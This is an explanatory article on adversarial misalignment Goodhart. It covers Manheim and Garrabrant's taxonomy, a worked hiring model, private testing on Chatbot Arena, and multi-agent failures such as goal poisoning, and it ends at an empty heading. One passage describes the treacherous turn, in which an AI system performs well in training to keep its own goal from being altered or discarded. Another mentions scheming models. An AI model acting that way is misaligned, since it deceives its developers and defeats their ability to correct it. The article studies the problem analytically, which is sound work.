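# Adversarial misalignment Goodhart: how an agent exploits the metric a regulator selects on

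## What the failure is and how it differs from other metric failures

Adversarial misalignment Goodhart is a failure in which an agent exploits the metric a regulator uses to make a choice. The regulator can be any person or institution choosing among people, systems or plans. It cannot directly measure what it cares about, so it selects on a metric that usually correlates with it. The agent has different goals and knows which metric the regulator will use. It acts before the regulator chooses, and the resulting choice serves the agent's goals. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant introduced the term in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and meant it to cover economic regulation and public policy as well as machine learning.

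The simplest example comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post that grew into the paper a few months later. Height correlates with basketball ability, so a team might draft players on height, but Garrabrant remarked that aspiring professionals "might just lie about their height". Suppose the team considers only players who report being 6'8" or taller. While nobody knows the rule, the reports are mostly honest and the rule works fairly well. Once players know it, a 6'5" player who badly wants a contract reports 6'8" and takes a place that a better player might have had.

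In the paper's terms, the team is the *regulator*, which means anyone who uses a metric to choose, whether or not they are a government. The player is an *agent*, a party with its own aims that can act on the same system. The regulator's *goal*, G, is what it wants but cannot observe directly, which here is a winning team. Its *metric*, M, is the measurable stand-in, which many authors call a proxy. G and M each assign a number to every possible state of the system, and the regulator keeps only the states where M is at least some threshold c. This narrowing is called *selection pressure*, and raising c increases it. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the metric makes its statistical link with the goal collapse.

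### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The effect is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a rewording from the 1990s.

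Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In Chicago, he observed, people trusted census figures more than voting figures, even though the vote had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided almost nothing, so few people had a reason to tamper with it.

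Campbell's wording has people in it, and Goodhart's does not. That difference matters, because a metric can fail with or without someone working against it. Garrabrant separated four mechanisms, and basketball serves for all of them:

- **Regressional:** selecting on a metric also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than his height suggests.
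- **Extremal:** very high values of the metric can lie in territory where the old relationship no longer holds, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** an intervention can break the link between metric and goal, or push on a link that never ran in that direction, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with a different goal breaks the link, as the lying player does.

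Regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur with no agent but the regulator, and the regulator can reduce them by learning more. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call regressional failure the easiest to overcome, since a regulator that knows how noisy its metric is can use Bayes' rule to adjust high scores downward. Extremal failure worries them more, because a metric may look sound under weak optimisation and then fail under strong optimisation with little warning. Another agent poses a different problem because it reacts to the regulator's choice of metric, and data from before that choice cannot include the reaction.

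Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats adversarial Goodhart as one case of a broader problem rather than a separate category. In that problem, the environment the regulator acts in differs from the one it learned from. The description fits the height example, since the reported heights did change. But it groups a player who lies about his height with a change in the weather, even though the weather does not depend on which metric the team picks. The post makes a similar distinction when it warns that a plan built to withstand random noise will probably fail against noise that an opponent has selected.

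The adversarial category also overlaps with the other three, because it identifies who breaks the link and the others describe how it breaks. An agent can push the system to extremes where the metric stops working, add to the noise that causes regressional effects, or intervene causally. A player who lies about his height intervenes causally, because the lie sets the metric without changing his height. Garrabrant noted that extremes are especially convenient for an agent, because tampering with the few states that score very high is easier than tampering with all states.

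### From the 2017 post to the 2018 paper

In Garrabrant's original definition, V is the regulator's true goal, U is the proxy, and W is an agent's goal. The definition appears in *New paper*, a March 2018 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI alignment. V and W are naturally opposed because they draw on common resources. If the agent knows that the regulator is optimising U in the hope of getting V, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. High values of U then stop coinciding with high values of V. In the draft, the common resource is the limited number of places on a team's roster. Each place given to a player who lied about his height can't go to someone who might have helped the team win.

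The post's AI example is the treacherous turn, the worry that an AI system will behave well only while it is too weak to resist its developers. Here V is doing what humans want forever. The developers can't observe that, so they select on U, which is doing what humans want in the training cases where the system lacks the power to take over. W is whatever the system wants to do with the universe.

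A system that wants V will score well on U, and so will a system that wants W and understands that its developers may alter or discard it if it scores badly. After selection, the developers have a high-scoring system but cannot tell from the score which kind it is. A stricter threshold would not help, since both kinds can clear it.

This argument concerns systems that understand their own situation, which early experimenters did not have. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to carry it out. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would manage it, and cautioned that the patterns they had measured might then break down.

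Garrabrant applied the same scheme to a more abstract case, the universal prior, which is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis about the data. The user wants a hypothesis that predicts well forever (V) but can only check that it has predicted well so far (U). In principle, a hypothesis could contain an agent that predicts well for a while to gain influence, then uses its later predictions to manipulate the world (W). This has the same structure as the treacherous turn, with a hypothesis in place of a trained system.

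The post had a single adversarial category, which covered everything from lying about one's height to a rogue superintelligence. The paper split it in two. Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial misalignment as the case where the agent "applies selection pressure knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure", and the regulator selects based on the metric. The two pressures must differ, because an agent that selected for the regulator's own goal would be helping. The agent must also apply its pressure first, so that the regulator chooses from options the agent has already shaped. The regulator either does not know what the agent wants or is not wary enough of the agent.

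Adversarial misalignment requires the agent to know how the regulator chooses, which makes it much narrower than "proxy failure". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use that term in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to cover Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and their relatives, and they argue that proxy failure requires no intention. The agents need not be conscious, or even active. It is enough that an agent has more than one way of producing the proxy and that feedback from the regulator can influence which way prevails. A peacock whose tail exaggerates his fitness is therefore a case of proxy failure, with the peahens as regulator, but not of adversarial misalignment, because he knows nothing about how peahens choose.

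### Where Cobra effects begin

The other half of the split takes its name from a story about colonial India that may not be true. British authorities offer a reward for dead cobras, people breed cobras to kill them for the reward, and the country ends up with more cobras than before. John and colleagues retell a better-documented version from Hanoi. In the spring of 1902, French officials who feared bubonic plague began paying for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails running about the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. The officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

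In a Cobra effect, the regulator changes the agent's goal, usually with an incentive, and then relies on the agent to do the optimising. In Hanoi, for example, hardly anyone had a use for rat tails until the French started buying them. The paper represents this change by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's old goal. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The basketball player wanted a professional career before the team settled on a rule, and he would have lied about his age or weight if the team had selected on those.

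Cobra effects can be normal or non-causal. In a normal cobra effect, the agent changes what causes the metric, as when a rat breeder creates a supply of tails that the officials did not expect. In a non-causal one, the agent only selects on the metric, which causes extremal effects or worsens regressional ones. One of Campbell's examples looks non-causal. An employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, so the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

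AI training can produce either a Cobra effect or adversarial misalignment. Reward during training shapes a system's goals, so a system that comes to pursue high scores for their own sake looks like a Cobra effect, because the developers put the metric into its goal. In Garrabrant's treacherous turn, the system already has its own goal, W, and performs well to pass the selection with W intact.

In human institutions the two failures tend to overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversarial misalignment as the case closest to Campbell's law, yet one of Campbell's clearest illustrations is a Cobra case. Schools in Texarkana hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them by the gain in each pupil's test score. This payment gave the contractors a motive to inflate the scores, and they taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

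### The grant-maker

Adam Shimi, who has worked on AI alignment, described a borderline case to Manheim and Garrabrant. A grant-maker wants concrete applications from a very theoretical field, regardless of what the researchers are interested in, so it gives priority to proposals that promise them. The researchers write about applications in their proposals but continue doing theory. Shimi thought this was clearly adversarial misalignment.

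There is a good case for that reading. The researchers wanted to do theory before the funder came along, and the funder has not changed what they want. They have learned what it selects on, and they write their proposals so that it pays for the theory.

But a grant is money, so awarding it to promising applications looks a lot like paying a bounty. A formal model of scoring shows how quickly the distinction between selecting on a metric and rewarding it can disappear. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting outcomes, of the kind lenders use to allocate consumer credit. Each agent manipulates its data to maximise its predicted outcome minus the cost of the manipulation. The model has no separate prize for a good score, but the score is directly part of what the agent maximises, just as the regulator's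 metric is in the Cobra formula.

Taken strictly, that would make nearly every case of adversarial misalignment a Cobra effect, including the basketball draft, since a place on the team is worth a lot of money. But one could also say that the bounty in Hanoi never changed the rat breeders' goal, since they presumably wanted money all along and cared about tails only as a way to get it. Whether an incentive "modifies" a goal depends on whether goals include only what people want for its own sake or also what they want as a means to it, and the paper does not settle this.

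The distinction from the Cobra effect holds up better if one asks what the regulator is using the metric for. A funder may want to find the researchers who would do applied work anyway. It is then selecting, and a theorist who poses as an applied researcher is exploiting the selection. Or the funder may announce its priority to draw theorists towards applications. It is then using money to change what they do, and proposals full of empty promises are a Cobra effect. The same proposal could be either failure, depending on the funder's aim. Shimi's grant-maker ignores what the researchers want and only ranks their proposals, so his own label fits best.

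## How acting first turns the regulator's choice to the agent's use

Adversarial misalignment happens in three steps. First, the agent learns which metric the regulator will use, either from the regulator's announcement or from its past choices. Next, the agent removes some of the possible states. Finally, the regulator uses its metric to select from the states that remain, so its choice can serve the agent even if it applies the metric correctly.

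Suppose an employer wants capable staff but cannot observe ability, so he hires on interview scores. The recruiter who draws up the list of candidates wants jobs for her friends. The employer might notice if she listed only friends, so she lists friends who interview well and strangers who interview badly. The list looks fair because half the people on it are strangers. The employer then hires the candidates who interviewed best, all of whom are the recruiter's friends.

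### The 2018 model

Manheim and Garrabrant give a model with this structure, which they label "Campbell's Law". It has two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The subscripts R and A stand for regulator and agent. G_R is the regulator's goal, here a candidate's ability, and M_R is its metric, the interview score. X is everything else that affects the score, such as charm, nerves or luck. G_A is the agent's goal, which is high for friends and low for strangers. M_A is the metric the agent selects on, which it chooses after seeing M_R.

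The trick works because the second equation multiplies its two factors. A product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so M_A is high for a friend with a lot of charm and also for a stranger with very little. Selecting for high M_A therefore ties friendship to charm on the recruiter's list without raising the share of friends, so it doesn't help her by itself. It helps her only when the employer selects for high scores, because that also selects for high X, and the people on this list with high X are friends.

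In a small numerical example, ability and X can each be -1, 0 or 1, and G_A is 1 for a friend and -1 for a stranger. There is one candidate for each combination, 18 in all, so the three quantities are independent. The employer keeps anyone whose score is at least 1, and the recruiter keeps anyone whose M_A equals 1.

| Who selects | Candidates left | Average score (M_R) | Average ability (G_R) | Average for the agent (G_A) |
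|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer only | 6 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Recruiter only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recruiter, then employer | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When the employer selects alone, half of the average score of 4/3 is ability and the other half is X. This is an ordinary regressional effect, and the recruiter's scheme relies on it. Her own selection changes none of the averages. But once the employer selects from her list, both hires are friends, and their average score is higher and their average ability lower than when the employer selects alone. An employer who watched only scores would think her list better than an ordinary one. The pass rate would not reveal her scheme either, since one candidate in three passes in both cases. The only sign of it in the scores is a somewhat wider spread across her list, because she has removed everyone whose X was 0.

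In this model the agent's gain is more dependable than the regulator's loss. Suppose the recruiter is gentler and removes only the candidates whose M_A is -1, the charming strangers and the awkward friends. The employer then hires four people, three of them friends, with an average ability of 3/4. That is better than the 2/3 it would have got without her, because the two charming strangers it would otherwise have hired had an average ability of only 1/2. Or suppose the employer insists on a score of 2. Everyone it hires then has an ability of 1, whether or not the recruiter interferes, but her interference still ensures that a friend gets the job.

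In this example, the agent could get the same result without M_A. A recruiter who sent all nine friends would also get only friends hired, and the average ability of the people hired would stay at 2/3. Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss this alternative. One possible reason to avoid it is concealment, as in the story above. Another is competition. If the employer also hears from other recruiters, the recruiter's friends must score well to be hired.

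### A condition the paper leaves out

Manheim and Garrabrant add a claim about correlation. If X follows a normal distribution with mean µ and variance σ², they write, then G_A and M_A have zero correlation over all states, and a positive correlation among the states the regulator selects. The zero needs a condition that the paper does not state. When X and G_A are independent, a short calculation gives

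Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² · X] − E[G_A] · E[G_A · X] = E[X] · Var(G_A).

So the covariance is the mean of X times the variance of G_A, and if G_A varies, it is zero only when X has a mean of zero. If G_A averages zero, the correlation is µ/√(µ² + σ²), which is about 0.71 when µ equals σ. In the hiring story, µ equal to σ would mean that most candidates interview better than their ability warrants, and a recruiter selecting on M_A would then favour friends before the employer did anything.

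This error is easy to fix and doesn't undermine the idea behind the model. The agent can subtract the mean of X, µ, and use G_A · (X − µ) as its metric. The correlation over all states is then zero, as claimed.

The same formula explains why a correlation appears after the regulator selects. The employer ignores friendship, so X and G_A stay independent among the six people it would choose from the full list of 18. But the average of X in that group is 2/3 instead of 0, because people with high X tend to score higher. The correlation between G_A and M_A is therefore 0 among all 18 candidates but about 0.82 among those six, so M_A becomes a good metric for the recruiter only after the employer's selection.

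### Three routes to the same result

In the model, the agent exploits noise rather than extremes or a causal intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that altering the causal structure could produce the same effect as selecting on M_A, and they doubt that the difference matters much to the dynamics. It does matter for interpreting a high score.

Suppose an education authority wants children to learn and uses test scores to decide which schools stay open. A head teacher wants her school to stay open, whether or not the children learn.

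She could have every pupil sit the test several times and report the best result. Each reported score would be genuine, but a pupil's best sitting is usually a lucky one. If luck is independent between sittings and normally distributed, the best of two sittings beats the average by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the best of five by 1.16. The authority would have selected partly on luck anyway, and repeated sittings add more luck to the scores it uses.

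She could also drill the pupils until their scores go beyond the validated range. Suppose researchers have found that, between 40 and 80, higher scores predict better reading a year later, and the school drills its pupils until they score 95. Learning may still rise with the score above 80, but more slowly than before. Or the last 15 points may come entirely from familiarity with the format. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate kinds of extremal failure, because in the first the authority's rule was too simple and in the second the relationship between score and learning has changed. The authority can't use data from ordinary schools to tell which failure it faces.

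Or she could leak the answers, which sets the score directly without changing how much anyone learns. Manheim and Garrabrant use a similar example, a teacher who changes grades, and point out that its category depends on the teacher's role. It is plain causal Goodhart if she is the regulator, because she has spoiled her own metric, but not if she is an agent spoiling someone else's.

Scores on a fresh test with new questions would fall back at the school that reported its luckiest sittings and collapse at the school that leaked the answers. The drilled pupils might well score 95 again, since they have practised for this kind of test.

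### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers have had an opportunity much like the repeated sittings. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score, similar to an Elo rating in chess, and ranks the models by score. Journalists, customers and investors who follow the ranking are in the regulator's position, and the Arena score is their metric.

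Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of two million votes. They found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and then publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. They identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, a method they acknowledge is imperfect.

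A developer in this position is like a recruiter who can hold back her awkward friends but can't control the strangers. The developer can still do well, because every score depends partly on which prompts, opponents and voters the model happens to get, and the best of several scores will on average reflect more good luck than a single score.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two variants of a larger model, both of which had looked like strong candidates for release in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

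The site's operators disputed this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap (they give the lower score as 1054), so the difference is within the expected statistical noise. They are correct, since the intervals were roughly 20 points either way, and the intervals for the two larger variants overlap as well. But the objection is strange, because nobody had suggested that identical copies differ in quality. If noise alone can separate their scores by 17 points, a developer who may publish either score can gain those 17 points without improving the model.

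LMArena argued more convincingly that the advantage is small. Votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the effect of luck on its early score fades. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points once a model has 3,000 votes, and the advantage keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

A separate estimate is similar. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) resampled 4,676 Arena contests to estimate a developer's average gain from publishing the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. With a median of 163 votes per model, the gain was 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median for a newly launched model on the live site, the projected gain was 10 points. A drop of about this size is expected because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

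Ten points is a small difference, but neighbouring models are often so close that it could be enough to pass a rival or two, judging by the identical copies. Models are even closer together on some other leaderboards. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. Only three gaps were statistically significant on an ordinary test, even before allowing for private testing.

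Yang and Chen also found that 27 variants of one model should not count as 27 separate chances, because the variants tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Across the scenarios they tried, 27 related variants called for the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

More votes will not remove every advantage, however. X in the model covers anything that raises the score without serving the goal, some of which does not depend on the number of votes. Arena's voters may prefer a chatty style that other users find tiresome, and a variant with that style will keep its lead however many of them vote. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit of private testing, which is true if the best model for Arena's voters is also the best for everyone else.

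Llama 4 gave some reason for doubt. A version called Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena and took second place, but Gizmodo's *Meta Cheated on AI Benchmarks* reported that it was chattier than the version Meta released to the public. LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reported that LMArena later changed its rules and tested the released version, which placed behind older competitors.

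Singh and colleagues also tested this kind of tailoring by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a standard rival, while the copy whose training data was 70% from Arena won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the first copy scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%. The Arena data improved the model on Arena's sort of prompt but not on the general test, which makes this case more like the drilled school than the lucky one. LMArena objected that an AI judge scored the ArenaHard answers, so the result does not show what human voters would do. The objection fairly limits what the experiment can show about the size of the effect.

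The two sides also disagree about who could test private variants. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories, and concluded that only certain developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Both could be true, since the option may have been open to developers who didn't know about it. LMArena promised to state the rule explicitly, and to mark scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until it had collected 2,000 new votes.

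The paper's lead author and several co-authors work at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their experience as entrants prompted the study. Both they and LMArena have an interest in the outcome.

The study also doesn't establish intent, which a case of adversarial misalignment requires. It describes "apparent willful participation" in gaming the scores, but it had no data on how Meta's private variants scored or how Meta used those scores. Meta may have had an ordinary reason to test them, since developers normally finish with several candidate models and have to choose one. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", referring to the use of different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly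 don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remark makes deliberate gaming by Meta more plausible in general, but it is not evidence of why the company tested 27 variants on Arena.

### What the model leaves out

In the 2018 model the agent loses nothing by selecting. But the recruiter discards 12 of her 18 candidates, and if she earned a fee for each person she sent, she would lose two-thirds of her possible fees. Real manipulation usually has a cost, as it does in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. On Arena the cost to developers was probably low, since they had to produce the variants but the public voted for free.

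The agent in the model also knows the regulator's metric exactly, and its gain depends heavily on this knowledge. Suppose the recruiter prepares her list of charming friends and awkward strangers, but the employer uses a sceptical panel that marks charm down, so that the score is G_R − X. Both hires are now strangers, and her average falls from 1 to -1. If she thought the two kinds of panel equally likely, her expected gain would be zero.

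In the model, the regulator applies one fixed threshold. It doesn't consider who drew up the list, and it can't change its rule after a bad round because there are no later rounds. LMArena, by contrast, did change its rules after the Maverick episode, and any developer planning its next release would have to take that into account.

Later formal work on Goodhart's law has mostly studied metrics with no opponent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens to the goal as selection on the metric grows without limit, allowing the error in the metric to depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more, the correlation between goal and metric falls to zero while the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign case. In another example, where very large errors are fairly common, the goal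 falls to its minimum, which they call the strong case.

In both examples, the link between goal and error is fixed before anyone selects. But the recruiter creates a link between friendship and charm because she has seen what the employer will reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the case of a malicious or adversarial player to future work.

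## When AI systems exploit one another: the 2019 extension

A few months after the 2018 paper, its co-author Manheim posted a draft for feedback, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* (September 2018). In it, he called the paper's account of adversaries incomplete and wrote that it "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". In that framing, the regulator chooses, the agent exploits the choice, and they never swap roles. This fits poorly when two programs trade in the same market, because each chooses by its own metric and affects the prices the other sees, and neither is in charge.

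The draft grew into Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which replaces the regulator and the agent with a *victim*, V, and an *opponent*, O, either of which may be an AI system. A multi-agent failure occurs when an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not they intend the harm. The underlying cause is the victim's incomplete model of how others can influence the system.

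Manheim used poker to explain why such models stay incomplete. Without betting, two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals. Betting, even when limited to at most three rounds per stage, raises the number of situations to around 10^18. A player also has to work out what each bet reveals about the hidden cards, allow for bluffs, and consider what her own bets give away. She can't represent all this, so she relies on a simplified model of the other players. Software often simplifies further by treating other agents' behaviour as noise or assuming that none of them is hostile.

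Complexity alone does not make a player exploitable, though. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players take turns dealing, there is a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, and it needs no model of that opponent. Researchers had essentially found one for two-player limit hold'em by 2015, as the paper acknowledges. That guarantee disappears with three or more players, and most markets have far more than three.

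### The five failure modes

The 2019 list covers failures with and without an opponent:

1. **Accidental steering:** several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, as when fishing fleets in different regions each take a modest catch and the whole stock collapses.
2. **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
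3. **Adversarial misalignment:** an opponent uses its model of the victim to pick cases where the victim's own model does badly, or where the victim's choice serves the opponent.
4. **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it, as with fake product reviews.
5. **Goal co-option:** an opponent controls a computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and alters the victim's reward, data or output.

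The same weakness can lead to an accident or an attack. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. That was accidental steering. But people commenting on his blog pointed out that someone could get a discount by quoting false prices to such programs, which would be input spoofing.

### Goal poisoning

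Manheim gave two models of adversarial misalignment. In *adversarial goal poisoning*, the two parties want exactly opposite things:

G_V = x

G_O = −x

M_V = X, where X is normally distributed with mean x and variance σ²(y)

M_O = (X, y)

The victim wants x to be high but sees only X, a noisy reading of x. The amount of noise depends on y, which the opponent takes into account and the victim doesn't. The employer in the hiring story could even gain slightly, but in goal poisoning the victim loses whatever the opponent gains.

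In chess, for example, an engine may learn to choose the openings that its opponent, the victim, plays worst. Let x be how good a move really is for the victim, X the score that the victim's program gives the move, and y how unfamiliar the position is. The program scores ten moves and plays the highest-scoring one. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score contains independent noise with standard deviation s.

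The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Noise raises the standard deviation of the scores to √(1 + s²), so the winning score averages 1.54 × √(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that score is true value, so the winner's true value averages 1.54/√(1 + s²).

| Noise (s) | Average winning score | Average true value of that move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
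| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 15.46 | 0.15 |

Suppose the opponent steers the game from a familiar position, where s is 1, to an unfamiliar one, where s is 3. The victim's move is now worth less than half as much, but the victim's program scores it more than twice as highly. If those scores were used to measure the program's performance, the game would appear to be going very well.

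Noise alone can't push the average true value below zero, the average the victim would get by moving at random. To do more damage, the opponent has to find cases that are actually bad for the victim. In the paper, the opponent selects for both large y and small X, but these aims partly conflict. A score of -2 corresponds to an average true value of -1 when s is 1, but only -0.2 when s is 3. Noise therefore helps the opponent when the victim is choosing among high scores, but protects the victim when all the scores are low.

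A victim that knew y could sometimes avoid being exploited. Suppose one move scores 3 with noise of 1, and another scores 5 with noise of 3. Their expected true values are 1.5 and 0.5, so the victim should play the move that scored 3, while a program that compares raw scores would play the other. If all ten moves are equally noisy, however, knowing y lowers the value the victim should expect from the best-looking move but doesn't change which move that is.

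The opponent needs to know how the victim scores its options, and it may be able to find this out on its own. Manheim pointed to 2016 work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues on "stealing" machine-learning models through the interfaces that companies offer to customers. An attacker with a good enough copy could look for the victim's weak spots in private.

### Optimization theft

The other model, *adversarial optimization theft*, uses the 2018 equations with different letters. The employer is now the victim and the recruiter is the opponent. Manheim called the opponent's metric "a purely parasitic choice" because it benefits the opponent only once the victim selects. The opponent uses the victim's choice for its own goal, whereas in goal poisoning it spoils that choice.

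### A power market and a stock market

In October 2018, Manheim (2018) wrote in *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems*, an early version of the paper, that such failures were "not yet observed in practice". The April 2019 version describes them as "already occurring, largely unnoticed".

One of its cases is the American energy company Enron. Some electricity markets use a program to decide which plants run and what they earn, and producers know the rule it optimises. According to Manheim, an owner of power plants or transmission lines can time maintenance to shift prices, and Enron did so.

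A made-up market shows how this could pay. Demand is 120 megawatts. The program buys the cheapest power first and pays every plant it uses the price of the most expensive one. One company owns two 50-megawatt plants that produce power at $20 per megawatt-hour. Its rivals own two more plants of the same size, one charging $30 and the other $90. With all four available, the price is $30 and the company makes a profit of $1,000 an hour. If it closes one of its plants for maintenance, the program must also buy from the $90 plant. The price rises to $90, and the company makes a profit of $3,500 an hour from the plant it kept open.

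The program picks the cheapest power on offer in both cases, and its measure of cost stays accurate. But it doesn't account for an owner who closes a plant to raise the price. This example therefore fits the 2019 definition, which involves an incomplete model, better than the 2018 one, in which the link between metric and goal breaks down.

Manheim described Enron's manipulation as legal. He cited a *Los Angeles Times* story from May 2002, when investigations of Enron's trading were still under way, so the word deserves some caution. He introduced the case as an example of what one AI system can do to another, but in this case a company run by people exploited an automated system.

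Financial trading comes closer, because there can be programs on both sides. In momentum ignition, a trader buys a stock quickly enough to push up its price. Other traders' algorithms treat the rise as the start of a trend and buy too, pushing the price higher, and the first trader sells to them at a profit. Manheim, relying on a 2014 report by the US Congressional Research Service, classed this as adversarial misalignment when the trades are real. In that case the price has actually moved, but the victim is wrong about why.

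A trader can also post orders and cancel them before anyone can accept them. This is called spoofing. It is illegal, and it belongs to the fourth mode because the orders are false evidence of demand. The victim may respond the same way to both tricks, but a check for cancelled orders would catch only the spoofer.

Good evidence about either trick is hard to get. In a comment under *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim said that during his policy work on high-frequency trading, it was "really really hard" to get traders to share details of their strategies. He suspected that it would be even harder to learn about manipulative strategies.

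### The principal-agent objection

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates a task to another that has different aims and better information. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, told Manheim that adversarial misalignment was a special case of this problem, and that input spoofing and goal co-option looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment. Of the five modes, only accidental steering was new to Shah.

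Manheim granted many of the links. He thought there were enough of them to fill another paper, but doubted how much it would help applied work on AI coordination. His reason for not simply borrowing from game theory was that it usually assumes players know one another's objectives, whereas the failures he described arise when they don't. Shah answered that anyone who built on the work would have to search the older literature anyway or reinvent it.

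Some later researchers have sided with Shah. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the argument to large language models, whether a person delegates to a model or one model delegates to another. Its main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. The paper argues that economists who study incentive design had already defined the kinds of subversion that AI researchers recently named, and worked out ways to reduce them.

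The objection fits best where one party has delegated a task to another. An employer who asks a recruiter for a list of candidates can change the recruiter's contract to reward sending good ones. But a chess engine has delegated nothing to its opponent, and a trend-following fund has delegated nothing to the trader who sets off a false trend, so neither has a contract to improve. Shah's description suits the regulator and agent of 2018, but the 2019 extension to victims and opponents added parties who have no such relationship.

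Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, objected instead that the adversarial category was too broad to be very useful. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, the same writer softened this, calling it a good category that needed subdividing. The writer suggested separating incentives whose best possible outcome is wrong from incentives that go wrong along the way. For example, a tax of 10% on incomes up to a threshold and 15% on the whole of any higher income gives people just below the threshold a reason not to earn more. This example is closer to a Cobra effect than to adversarial misalignment, since the government creates the motive. The writer also suggested a category for agents that find it easier to corrupt the information a principal receives than to do what the principal wants.

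Replying to that post, Manheim agreed that many of the failures were principal-agent problems, but not all. Some were tragedies of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource, and in others one agent directly corrupted another. He also argued more broadly that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This fits goal poisoning, which is a regressional effect that somebody has deliberately made worse. It fits goal co-option less well, because an opponent who rewrites the victim's reward doesn't need a flaw in the original metric.

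The definitions of the modes also changed. Manheim's draft classed what became optimization theft as goal co-option, describing a case where an attacker finds "exploitable quirks in the goal function". By April 2019 it was a form of adversarial misalignment, and goal co-option covered only attacks through a system that the victim depends on. The later classification has the practical advantage of roughly sorting attacks by the access they require. The recruiter and the momentum trader need only take actions already available to them, whereas someone who rewrites a reward has to break into a computer or already control it.

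### What AI agents have done to one another

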